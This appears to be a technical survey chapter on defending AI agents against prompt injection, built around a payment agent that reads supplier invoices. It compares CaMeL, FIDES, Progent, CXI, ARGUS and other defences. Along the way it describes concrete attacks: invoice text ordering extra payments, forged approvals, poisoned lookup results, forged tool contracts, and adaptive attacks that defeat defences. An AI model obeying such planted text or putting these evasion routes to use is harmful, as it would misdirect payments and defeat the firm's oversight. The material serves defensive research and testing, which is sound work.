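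The invoice line that calls for a second payment does not cause one. Even if the quarantined model follows the line, it has no payment tool, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it. The program contains one payment, to the account on file. The line could still cause the quarantined model to return $4,900 for a $1,200 invoice, and the policy would allow that payment. But the extra money would go to Harlow, so an outsider would gain nothing, and a dishonest Harlow could have printed the higher figure on the invoice.

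The forged approval of a new account also fails, because no line of the program looks for approvals or takes an account from the email. The records on values matter if the bookkeeper instead asks the agent to pay "to the account on the invoice". The privileged model will then write a line that extracts the account from the email, and the program would pay a fraudster even though it follows the request faithfully. The policy blocks the payment because the account is recorded as coming from an outside sender.

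The false lookup result passes CaMeL's checks. The lookup tool returns the attacker's account, ending in 9023, instead of Harlow's, which ends in 4417. The interpreter labels the account number as coming from the firm's own records, the policy accepts that origin, and the payment goes out. CaMeL has worked as intended, because its design assumes that tools are trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states the same assumption for CaMeL, for FIDES and for its own system.

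Marking the lookup as untrusted wouldn't help, because the policy would then refuse every payment. The firm still needs to compare the number with its separate supplier list.

### FIDES and the arithmetic of labels

CaMeL's policies can express detailed conditions, but somebody has to write one for each tool, and Girrens and Wang point out that the guarantee is only as good as those policies. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that relies on a few general rules instead. FIDES applies information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software attaches labels to data, carries them through every computation and blocks uses that the labels forbid.

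Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read it. Data with labels $(i_1, R_1)$ and $(i_2, R_2)$ combine as

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

where $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is U if either label is U. The result is therefore only as trustworthy as its worst ingredient, and only people who could read both ingredients may read it. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, since there is no reliable way to know which parts the model used.

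Two rules then decide whether a tool call may run. A call with real consequences, such as a payment, needs a trusted label on both the decision to make the call and its arguments. A call that sends data to a group of people $P$ needs $P \subseteq R$, where $R$ is the set of permitted readers. The second rule limits what an attack can leak but doesn't stop an injection from determining which call the agent makes, so a careful deployment applies both.

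In the payment task, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's request | T | Everyone |
| Harlow's email | U | Bookkeeper, Harlow |
| The account lookup | T | Bookkeeper, accountant |

If an ordinary agent reads all three into one context, the combined label is

$$(T \sqcup U \sqcup T,\; \{\text{bookkeeper, Harlow}\} \cap \{\text{bookkeeper, accountant}\}) = (U, \{\text{bookkeeper}\})$$

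FIDES would block a payment from this context because the context is labeled untrusted (U). It would also block an email summarizing the context to the accountant, who isn't allowed to read Harlow's email.

With these rules alone, an agent could not make any payment after reading a single email. FIDES therefore borrows from the dual-model pattern. If a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Other results stay visible, which makes planning easier than in a design that hides every result.

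The decision to pay and the account now have trusted labels, but the amount is still untrusted because it came from the invoice, so the strict rule blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues allow a different requirement for each argument. In their example, a message's recipient must be trusted but its text need not be. The firm could likewise require a trusted account and let the invoice set the amount. This would allow inflated amounts, while the strict rule blocks them along with every normal payment, so the firm has to decide which risk it prefers.

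### The cost in completed tasks

In the 2025 results that Narisetty and colleagues cite, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. For a firm with 200 payments a month, the extra tokens would cost little compared with one stolen payment.

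Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the same benchmark with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its label checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. Adding the checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, so hiding data in variables mainly helps the agent do more work under the same rules. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

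| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES averages about 8 points more than the ordinary agent with checks, and the advantage grew to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. On the travel tasks, switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's score from 41% to 68%, which suggests that GPT-4o had trouble working with variables it couldn't look inside. The score fell in banking because many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks them on purpose.

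The 2026 results are less encouraging. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing what a tool returns, whereas all 60 tasks in their own benchmark do. For example, a shop may require the agent to log in with an emailed code before paying. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models, while undefended GPT-4o completed 53%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but that is weak evidence of its security because it completed no tasks.

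A score of zero is almost inevitable when a fixed plan can't handle any of the tasks in a benchmark. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, which is how CaMeL usually gets around a blocked call. The result is still a serious warning for anyone who wants a general assistant, but the payment agent's job can fit into four lines. DRIFT, a related defence, starts with a plan and has a second component review departures from it. It completed 30% to 37% of the tasks with the three commercial models, and attacks on it succeeded in 0.8% to 3.1% of cases.

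SPA, which Girrens and Wang introduced in August 2026, keeps the fixed plan but restricts the language the model writes it in. A plan can use only six kinds of step, such as calling a tool or repeating an action for each item in a list, so a checker can work out every label before anything runs. If the plan breaks a rule, SPA stops and does not let the model try again, because repeated tries might eventually produce a bad plan that passes.

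With GPT-5.4 nano, SPA completed 53% of AgentDojo's tasks without label checks and 29% with them. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs without the checks and in none with them. The benchmark measures the full loss in task completion but very little of the checks' benefit, because its attacks mostly try to make the agent do something extra, which a fixed plan already prevents. The checks are meant for cases where a correct plan receives a bad value. Girrens and Wang motivate their design with such a case, an invoice that contains the attacker's account number.

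SPA also handles requests that refer to earlier ones. Suppose the bookkeeper has the agent read an invoice on Monday and says on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores Monday's invoice with its untrusted label, and the invoice keeps that label when it is retrieved. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only a description of each stored item and why the agent fetched it, which is usually enough to choose the right one. In a version of the benchmark with several requests per task, plans retrieved a stored item from the right earlier request in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them.

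Girrens and Wang also tried hiding the descriptions of installed tools from the planning model, since a malicious tool's description could influence the plan. The model described the tools it wanted, and the software looked for installed tools that matched. About three-quarters of runs failed at that step, and the completion rate without label checks fell to 14%.

### Tasks in which outside text must choose the action

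The amount of freedom a request gives to outside text matters a great deal for security. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort requests by how much the user leaves open:

- The user gives the action and all its details, as in "pay $1,200 to the account ending in 4417".
- The user gives the action but leaves details to the content, as in "pay Harlow's latest invoice".
- The user leaves the action itself to the content, as in "do what Alice asks in her email".

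Across the defences tested, attacks succeeded far more often on requests that left the action open. This is unsurprising, because the user has delegated the choice. An attacker who can add a sentence to Alice's email only has to make it look like one more thing Alice wants. But a planning model can't write the plan without reading the email.

FIDES offers a partial solution that passes very little information from the untrusted text to the planning model. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and may return only yes or no. The planning model uses that answer to decide whether to continue. If it continues, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it.

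To support this, FIDES adds the data's type to its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a short list to free text. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a choice among eight possible actions carries at most three. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would block an untrusted paragraph.

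A one-bit answer is too short to contain an instruction, but it can still cause a wrong decision. If the payment agent asks the quarantined model whether an invoice repeats an earlier one, an attacker who gets a false "no" may be paid twice. Restricting the output limits the attacker to the listed options, so it helps only if the firm could tolerate every one of them.

The usual alternative is to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that gives the planning model the labels and rules so it can avoid calls that would need approval. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

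With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Kolluri and colleagues use these figures to argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based defences. Those comparisons counted only the tasks that a defended agent finished alone, but let the undefended agent take any action without approval. Companies rarely give agents that much freedom. GitHub's Copilot in Visual Studio Code, for instance, asks for approval of any call that does more than read. An agent with labels interrupts its user less often than an agent restricted in this way. This is a good argument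 for labels in programming assistants and the payment agent, though fewer interruptions are little help to someone whose task the defence blocks outright.

Endorsement is risky when a document mixes good and bad content. If the bookkeeper endorses Harlow's email so that the agent can use the amount, the forged approval in the same email becomes trusted too. Endorsing only the value "$1,200" would be safer. Girrens and Wang suggest a similar approach for future systems, in which each field has its own label and the label is upgraded only after a specific check.

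*APPA* (2026) addresses a related problem in long tasks. If labels can only become more restrictive, an agent that reads one untrusted document may be unable to do anything important for the rest of the session. APPA computes the label a call would produce before running it, then checks the actual result before adding it to the context. If there is a conflict, the policy directs the agent to a permitted way of continuing instead of ending the task. In tests that included office workflows, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Even if those runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 0.2%, and it covers only the attacks and policies tested.

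None of these methods settles which of these tasks an agent can do safely, a question Narisetty and colleagues call the deepest open problem in the area. For now, the practical advice is to make requests more specific. A bookkeeper who names the supplier and the action leaves an attacker far fewer ways to misdirect the agent than one who tells it to deal with the inbox.

### Influence that doesn't show in the words

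Untrusted text can also affect an action without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay Harlow today, using the amount and account from the firm's own records, if Harlow's email says the payment is overdue. Both arguments are trusted, but the email determines whether the agent makes the payment.

SPA handles this by giving a label to the circumstances in which a step runs. If that label is $pc$ before a branch and the condition of the branch has label $\lambda(p)$, every step inside the branch runs under

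$$pc' = pc \sqcup \lambda(p)$$

Here $T \sqcup U = U$, so the payment counts as untrusted and SPA refuses it. This works only if the branch is visible in the plan. When a model reads the email and makes the decision itself, the branch happens inside the neural network, and the log records only the email followed by the payment.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to trace this kind of influence. In one case, a web page causes a research agent to include a patient's private details in a memo, reworded so that no phrase from the page remains. In another, a poisoned search result changes which tool the agent calls next. In a third, the agent stores a confidential forecast in one session and puts it in a report several days later.

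The tool NeuroTaint examines the complete log after the agent has finished. It builds a graph that connects each outside source to later tool calls, including connections through memory, and compares texts by meaning as well as by wording. If it finds no match, it replaces the suspected source with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. On 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES scored 0.522 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

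Rewording untrusted text should not defeat FIDES, which, as Costa and colleagues describe it, gives a model's output the label of everything the model read. A paraphrase therefore stays untrusted, whereas a defence that searches for copied phrases would lose track of it. FIDES should also block consequential calls once the planning model has read the poisoned search result. The drawback is that it would block many harmless calls too, since it can't determine whether the source affected them. Cai and colleagues' benchmark scores systems on identifying which source influenced which call. This is useful for investigating an attack, but NeuroTaint does it too late to stop a payment.

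Labels are less effective against secrets that leak through an agent's behaviour. If an agent emails the accountant only when the firm's balance is low, anyone who can see whether an email was sent learns something about the balance, even if the email is blank. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, and Costa and colleagues explain that preventing them completely would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system, one through an indirect dependency and one through errors that an attacker can trigger. For the payment agent, a wrong account number is a greater risk than these leaks, but they would be a serious concern for an agent that handles medical records.

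### Misleading answers and wrong labels

An attacker may not need the agent to act if the agent can persuade its user to. The quarantined model can write a false or empty summary of an email without any forbidden tool call, and CaMeL's stated goals exclude preventing this. If the bookkeeper asks what Harlow wrote and reads in the agent's summary that the supplier has changed banks, they may update the records themselves. The next lookup will then return the attacker's account from a trusted source.

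SPA treats the answer to the user as another destination for data, and can replace a forbidden item with a mark showing that something is missing. Removing everything untrusted would make it impossible to summarize an email, so displaying the labels is probably a better use of them. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval screens show where data came from. An attacker who controls only the text can't alter that information. If the screen reads "Account ending in 9023, from an outside email" instead of "new account ending in 9023", the bookkeeper has a reason to stop.

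Untrusted text can also bias a judgement that the user did ask for. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads, in one of them, that leading experts consider it the best in its field. They require that

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

where $J$ is the agent's decision, $q$ the user's request, $d$ the data, and $\delta$ any added text that is irrelevant to the right answer. In their assessment, CaMeL fully protects the choice of actions and the flow of data, but it offers no protection for judgement or against dishonest tools. So if the firm asks the agent whether an invoice looks genuine, a few reassuring sentences from the fraudster could change the answer without breaking any rule.

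All of these designs also depend on how data is labeled when it enters. In their test of FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that any of AgentDojo's attacks used. This was a reasonable way to test whether the rules work, but a firm deploying its own agent has no list of the fields a future attacker will use. The perfect score therefore doesn't reflect the mistakes people make in labeling.

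Those mistakes are easy to make. A supplier record may contain a trusted account number next to a notes field into which staff paste parts of emails, so one label for the whole record would be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label a new email tool gives every sender the bookkeeper's authority. If unlabeled data were treated as untrusted, the same oversight would block legitimate payments, and somebody would notice within a day.

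## Checking each tool call before it runs

CaMeL and FIDES require a firm to build its agent around a special planner. A call gate is easier to add because it is ordinary code between an existing agent and its tools. When the model proposes a $1,200 payment, the gate reads the tool's name and its arguments, such as the amount and the recipient's account, then allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person.

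Two principles from 1970s computer security explain most gate designs. Complete mediation means every call passes through the gate, since an attacker will use any route around it. Least privilege means the agent has only the permissions its task needs, so the payment agent can't edit supplier records.

### Progent's rules and how they change

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a gate built on both principles. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients. The gate handles a proposed call in this order:

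1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. If a "forbid" rule matches the arguments, it blocks the call.
3. If an "allow" rule matches, it runs the call unchanged.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

After blocking a call, the gate can end the task, ask the user, or send the model an error message with the reason. Progent normally sends the message, so an agent that has just attempted a malicious transfer can still finish the user's job.

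People write the permanent rules, which can come from the organization, the developer and the user in a fixed order of priority. A language model writes the rules for each task using only the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside text. Shi and colleagues treat the request and the tool list as trusted, although whoever supplies a tool usually writes its description.

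Some tasks, such as doing the jobs listed in Alice's email, need new permissions along the way. After each tool call, the model first decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the result of the call. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy $P'$ to replace the old policy $P$. A solver, which is a program that proves statements in formal logic, then checks whether

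$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

where $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows. If this holds, the new policy adds no permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. An injection that fools the policy-writing model therefore can't add a permission unnoticed.

A false tool output can still do damage without adding any permissions. Suppose the starting policy allows a payment to any account, because the bookkeeper didn't specify one. The lookup returns the attacker's account, ending in 9023, and the model narrows the policy to allow payments only to that account. The solver accepts the change, and the gate would now refuse a payment to the supplier's real account.

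On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another agent benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the system approved every new permission automatically to imitate a careless user. The starting policy alone brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

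The AgentDojo figures exclude two attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the hotel data could change it directly, and that even a person couldn't detect the change. The exclusion is fair in a test of planted instructions, but the same reasoning puts tool-output substitution outside Progent's scope.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile tool outputs may cause the update step to loosen the rules. The solver detects any loosening, so the second risk depends on who approves the change.

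### Progent on a small open model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the task policies. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications with every attack goal for that application, and ran the whole study three times.

Their adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the policy. It presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorized step to try to make the model add the necessary permission. The table gives the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reached their goal. Its last row gives the average share of user tasks completed under attack.

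| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messages | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped, but the low figure for the adaptive attack may be due more to the attack than to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording meant to persuade the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try an attack optimized with access to the model's weights, or one that uses only tools the policy already allows. They consider the result consistent with fixed code outside the model being harder to defeat than a detector, but not proof of it.

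The undefended agent ignored every injection in the office tasks, so those tasks add little to the comparison. Without them, the three averages would be 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

The fall in utility came almost entirely from Slack and office work. In banking, the agent completed 31.9% of tasks under the standard attack, with or without Progent. That is encouraging for a payment agent, but the completion rate is too low for a firm to use it. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

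For the bookkeeper, the biggest gap is the untested attack through permitted tools, such as the invoice line that orders a second payment.

### Checking where each argument came from

A Progent rule can test whether an account number is on a list, but it doesn't record where the agent got the number. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a gate, CXI, that does. Before a call runs, CXI requires three kinds of authority:

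- **Field authority.** Each argument that affects the outcome must come from a source that the policy accepts for that argument.
- **Effect authority.** If the tool will interpret an argument, as it would a database command or a change to a program, trusted code must have authorized exactly what that argument will do.
- **Invocation authority.** The call needs a one-time permission, which the gate uses up when the call runs. A repeat needs another.

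The gate ties all three to a manifest of the exact call. If anything in the call changes after the check, the manifest no longer matches and the call fails.

Outside text can still supply values. Trusted code might check that the amount on an invoice is plausible and release it for use only as the payment amount. The approval field accepts only a reference to an approval in the firm's own system, so the word "approved" copied from an email never counts. CXI would stop the forged approval, and a policy that issued one payment permission per request would stop the extra payment. A false lookup result would pass, because CXI relies on tools to return true results.

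In 400 episodes of programming work, no call ran without all three kinds of authority, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the effect was never authorized, and 35 because the authorized action didn't complete the task. The gate also admitted 204 calls on AgentDojo without a violation. As with signatures, the lack of violations follows mostly from the design. The gate was still necessary, because in one adversarial test the models proposed an unauthorized argument in 196 of 300 cases.

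Writing the policy takes the most work. The policies for 24 kinds of action covered 149 fields, and 85 of these needed protection. A review of the first version found 18 faults, nine of them serious. One fault was accepting approval in ordinary language, the weakness that the forged approval exploits.

### Judging whether the evidence supports the call

ARGUS, the defence Weng and colleagues built for attacks tailored to the agent's task, doesn't need a source rule for every field. It uses a language model to judge whether the evidence justifies a call:

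1. It keeps a graph that links each action to the text that led to it, and each new text to the action that fetched it.
2. It splits new text into passages and marks each as benign or anomalous, partly by checking whether earlier benign evidence supports it.
3. Before any call that changes something, it traces every argument back to the passages behind it.
4. If an argument rests on an anomalous passage, it checks whether the benign passages alone would support the same value.
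5. It compares the whole call with three limits taken from the user's request.

In the electricity-bill example, the attacker's note says compliance policy requires a service charge. The agent never looked up such a policy, so ARGUS marks the claim as anomalous and blocks the extra transfer. The user's payment can still go ahead because the rest of the bill supports it.

On 320 tailored attacks against GPT-4o-mini, ARGUS reduced the success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. With ARGUS, the agent completed 87.5% of clean tasks, compared with 92.5% without a defence, and used 24% more tokens. When attackers knew the full design and could see why each earlier attempt had failed, 5.9% of attacks succeeded. For attacks hidden in messages passed between agents, the rate rose from 2.5% to 15%. Weng and colleagues ran only the final version of each rewritten attack, and ran it only once, so a more persistent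 attacker might do better.

One of the successful adaptive attacks used a forged invoice in which the attacker's account was the only evidence of where to send the money. The payment followed logically from that evidence, so ARGUS allowed it. A false lookup result would probably get past ARGUS for the same reason. Weng and colleagues conclude that agents also need signed records and checks across several records.

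*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposed action with an alternative instead of judging it alone. In the paper's running example, the user asks the agent to pay account B, but the invoice tells it to pay account C. Blocking the transfer would leave the invoice unpaid, whereas paying B would complete the task safely.

PROVISO is a small neural network that reads the user's request, the outside text and both actions, with a learned marker showing which is which. It estimates the value $\hat{V}(x,a)$ of each action $a$ in situation $x$, meaning how likely the action is to be both safe and useful, and chooses

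$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\hat{V}(x,a) - \tau_a\big]$$

The offsets $\tau_a$ determine how readily it departs from the agent's own proposal. In some settings the alternative is simply a refusal.

On AgentDojo, 0.28% of attacks succeeded with PROVISO, and the agent completed 85.4% of user tasks under attack. The low attack rate comes mainly from the existing defences BIPIA and DRIFT, which had attack rates of 0.20% and 0.32% on their own. PROVISO chose between two complete attempts at each task produced with those defences, which added about four percentage points of utility. There is little evidence that its source markers matter. In a test on detecting malicious skills, removing them changed the score by only half a point, well within the margin of error.

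Yan and colleagues also built a payment task in which the ledger and payment notes contradicted the user's authorization in a quarter of cases. PROVISO made the correct transfer in about 88% of cases and an unsafe one in fewer than 0.4%. But PROVISO needs examples with known outcomes from each new setting. Choosing between two complete attempts also requires an environment that can be reset after each one, and a firm can't reset a real bank account. The study didn't include attacks adapted to PROVISO.

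| Gate | Condition for allowing a payment | What applies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The tool and arguments match an "allow" rule and no "forbid" rule | Fixed code, with task rules written by a model |
| CXI | The arguments, their effect and the call itself all have accepted authority | Fixed code, with rules written by people |
| ARGUS | Benign evidence supports the arguments, and the call fits the request | A language model |
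| PROVISO | The payment has a higher estimated value than the alternative | A small trained network |

ARGUS is the most flexible of the four when the user leaves the action open, as in "do what Alice asks in her email". But it relies on a language model's judgement, which persuasive text can influence, unlike fixed code. Explicit rules are the safer choice for the payment agent, and writing them is manageable because the agent has three tools and one kind of task.

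### Forged tool contracts

A gate also depends on accurate information about the tools. In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) examined this problem in their own gate, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). RACG hides dangerous tools from the model, so an injection can't make the model call them. It selects the tools to hide based on their contracts, which list what each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires.

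RACG first finds the most efficient sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal. It then shows the model the next tool in that sequence, unless the tool is high-risk and lacks authorization. If the user wants a summary of an email, the tool for sending email stays hidden even if it is relabelled as low-risk, because it doesn't produce summaries.

An attacker can get further by also forging the contract's description of what a tool needs and produces. If the forged contract lists the summary as something the email-sending tool can produce immediately, RACG ranks that tool as the best route to the goal. If the attacker also lowers the tool's risk label, RACG shows the tool to the model. This attack worked for all eight dangerous tools tested against a simulated agent that obeyed every injected instruction it could. It also worked in every trial on six real models, including Claude Opus 4.8.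 Increasing RACG's penalty for risky tools didn't help.

Iyer and Babu's defense, ContractGuard, accepts contracts only from trusted signers, compares their important fields with a signed reference copy, and discards any kind of output that the contract doesn't declare. The researchers tried all 256 combinations of forgeries in their model against each tool. None succeeded against all three checks, but at least one did whenever any check was missing. The result depends on the reference copy being genuine, because ContractGuard would also restore fields from a forged copy.

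Hiding tools does little to protect the payment agent, which needs a dangerous tool to do its job. In Iyer and Babu's own test, a contract attack on a tool for transferring funds gained nothing, because the task already gave the agent legitimate access to it. ContractGuard's output check wouldn't catch the false lookup either, because the lookup still returns an account number, as the contract specifies. The check also happens after the tool has run, so it can't recall money already sent. For irreversible actions, Iyer and Babu suggest adding a trial run, a sandbox or human confirmation.

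### A policy for the payment agent

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from Harlow, the supplier. A policy with an amount limit, a known-payee rule and a confirmation rule could look like this:

```
forbid send_payment if amount > 5000                       -> ask the bookkeeper
forbid send_payment if account != supplier_list[supplier]  -> hold and phone the supplier
forbid send_payment if this request already led to one     -> ask the bookkeeper
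allow  send_payment otherwise
allow  read_email, look_up_account
forbid every other call
```

The gate must take the supplier's name from the bookkeeper's request and find that supplier's account in `supplier_list`, the separate list of accounts that staff confirmed by phone. If the gate accepted any account on the list, a dishonest supplier could collect a payment meant for Harlow. If it took the account from the lookup server instead, it would be comparing the attacker's number with itself.

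Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of a call, so the harness would have to insert Harlow's listed account into the rule at the start of the task, and a separate counter would have to enforce the confirmation rule. CXI's one-time permissions could serve as that counter.

Assume the firm makes 200 legitimate payments a month. Of these, 10% are above $5,000, 3% go to suppliers whose list entry is out of date, and 5% are necessary second payments under one request. Each attack tries to send $1,200 to the account ending in 9023, and the bookkeeper rejects any payment they didn't ask for.

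| Rule | Stops the payment ordered by the invoice? | Stops the forged approval? | Stops the false lookup? | Legitimate payments delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount limit | No | No | No | 20 |
| Known payee | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Confirmation | If Harlow's payment goes first | No | No | 10 |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 34 |

If the three causes of delay are independent, the combined number delayed is $200 \times (1 - 0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 34$. The known-payee rule provides nearly all the protection and causes the fewest delays.

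The other rules cover gaps in the known-payee rule. An invoice could trick the agent into paying Harlow twice, and the known-payee rule would allow both payments because the account is correct, but the confirmation rule would hold the second. However, if the agent pays the attacker before Harlow, the confirmation rule alone would let the theft through and hold the genuine payment.

The amount limit reduces the loss when an attacker has also altered the supplier list. In the earlier example of 200 payments, an average of 0.04 thefts a month got past the comparison with that list. If the bookkeeper catches every theft above $5,000, the average loss is at most $0.04 \times \$5{,}000 = \$200$ a month. If 20 delays seem too many for that protection, the firm could raise the limit.

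### Asking a person to approve

All three rules eventually refer a payment to a person. Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers can then target that person's judgement, and that too many requests can cause approval fatigue, where people start approving requests without reading them.

Suppose four of the month's attacks are false lookups. If the bookkeeper has to approve every payment, they see 204 requests, of which 2% are fraudulent. If only the known-payee rule holds payments, they see ten requests, of which 40% are fraudulent. If they catch half of the frauds among the 204 requests and 95% among the ten, they miss on average two thefts a month when approving every payment and 0.2 when approving only the held ones. The catch rates are invented to illustrate how asking for approval more often can make a firm less safe.

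In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which should reduce approval fatigue. When a person reviewed the starting policy and every new permission, no attacks succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any malicious address. The result therefore shows what careful review can achieve, and a busy bookkeeper may be less careful. Approving a new permission also has wider consequences than approving one payment, because the permission covers every later call that matches it.

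Even a careful person can make the wrong decision if the approval screen contains forged information. A model misled by the forged approval may generate the explanation that Harlow has changed banks. A payment reference copied from an invoice might read "account change verified by finance" beside the approve button. CXI allows untrusted text in such fields as data, and Santos-Grueiro warns that this text can still influence people.

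The harness should therefore build the screen from its own records and keep the model's explanation and any outside text separate. Showing the source of the account number, as Kolluri and colleagues suggest, would expose the forged approval but make the false lookup look more trustworthy, because its source would be listed as the firm's own records. The screen also needs to show the result of the comparison, for example "Account to be paid: 9023. Account on supplier list: 4417."

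The approval must apply only to the exact payment shown on the screen. Otherwise, the bookkeeper could approve a payment to account 4417 and the agent could change the account before sending it. A manifest like CXI's prevents this because any change cancels the approval. The gate must also confirm that a person gave the approval. Claude for Chrome failed to do this when it accepted clicks generated by another extension.

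When the account doesn't match, a yes button is probably too easy to press. The screen could require the bookkeeper to phone Harlow on the number in the supplier list and type in the last four digits of the account number as Harlow reads them out. This would be a small burden at about ten calls a month, and neither the invoice nor the lookup server could supply the digits.

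## Testing the defences against an attacker who adapts

The bookkeeper's firm can now combine a filter, labels and a call gate, but it still has to find out how often an attacker would get paid. A published success rate is unreliable for this because it depends on how hard the tester tried to beat the defence. Some defences stop 99% of the attacks in a standard test but fewer than 5% of those written to beat them.

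### A test for the payment agent

A test that the firm could rely on would go roughly like this:

1. Fix the attacker's position. The tester decides which text the attacker can write (the invoice, the lookup result or a note in memory) and what the attacker knows about the agent and its defences.
2. Fix the budget. This covers the number of attempts per task, who or what writes the attacks, and what the attacker sees after each failure.
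3. Run every task without an attack, first with the defence off and then with it on. The difference shows what the defence costs in unfinished work and refused payments.
4. Run the same tasks with a fixed set of known attacks. A defence that fails here needs no further testing.
5. Let the attacker revise. After each failure, the attacker rewrites the attack and tries again until it works or the budget runs out.
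6. Repeat each successful attack several times in a fresh session, and judge it by where the money went.
7. Report attack success, completed tasks, false refusals and cost together.

Testers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker can't see the user's conversation with the agent, so a malicious email has to work across many different conversations. In other tests, the attacker can see everything. A supplier can easily guess what a payment agent does with an invoice, so the firm should assume a well-informed attacker who also knows how the defence works.

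Testing a weak defence for only a few rounds can make it look sound. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them through chat, with ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, the attacker had not extracted all three secrets from any defended model. In longer tests, written security rules failed at round 49, delimiters at 84, ranked instructions at 247 and a sandwich of reminders at 277. The attacker typically got almost nothing for a long time and then everything in a single round, so early success was weak evidence that a defence would keep working.

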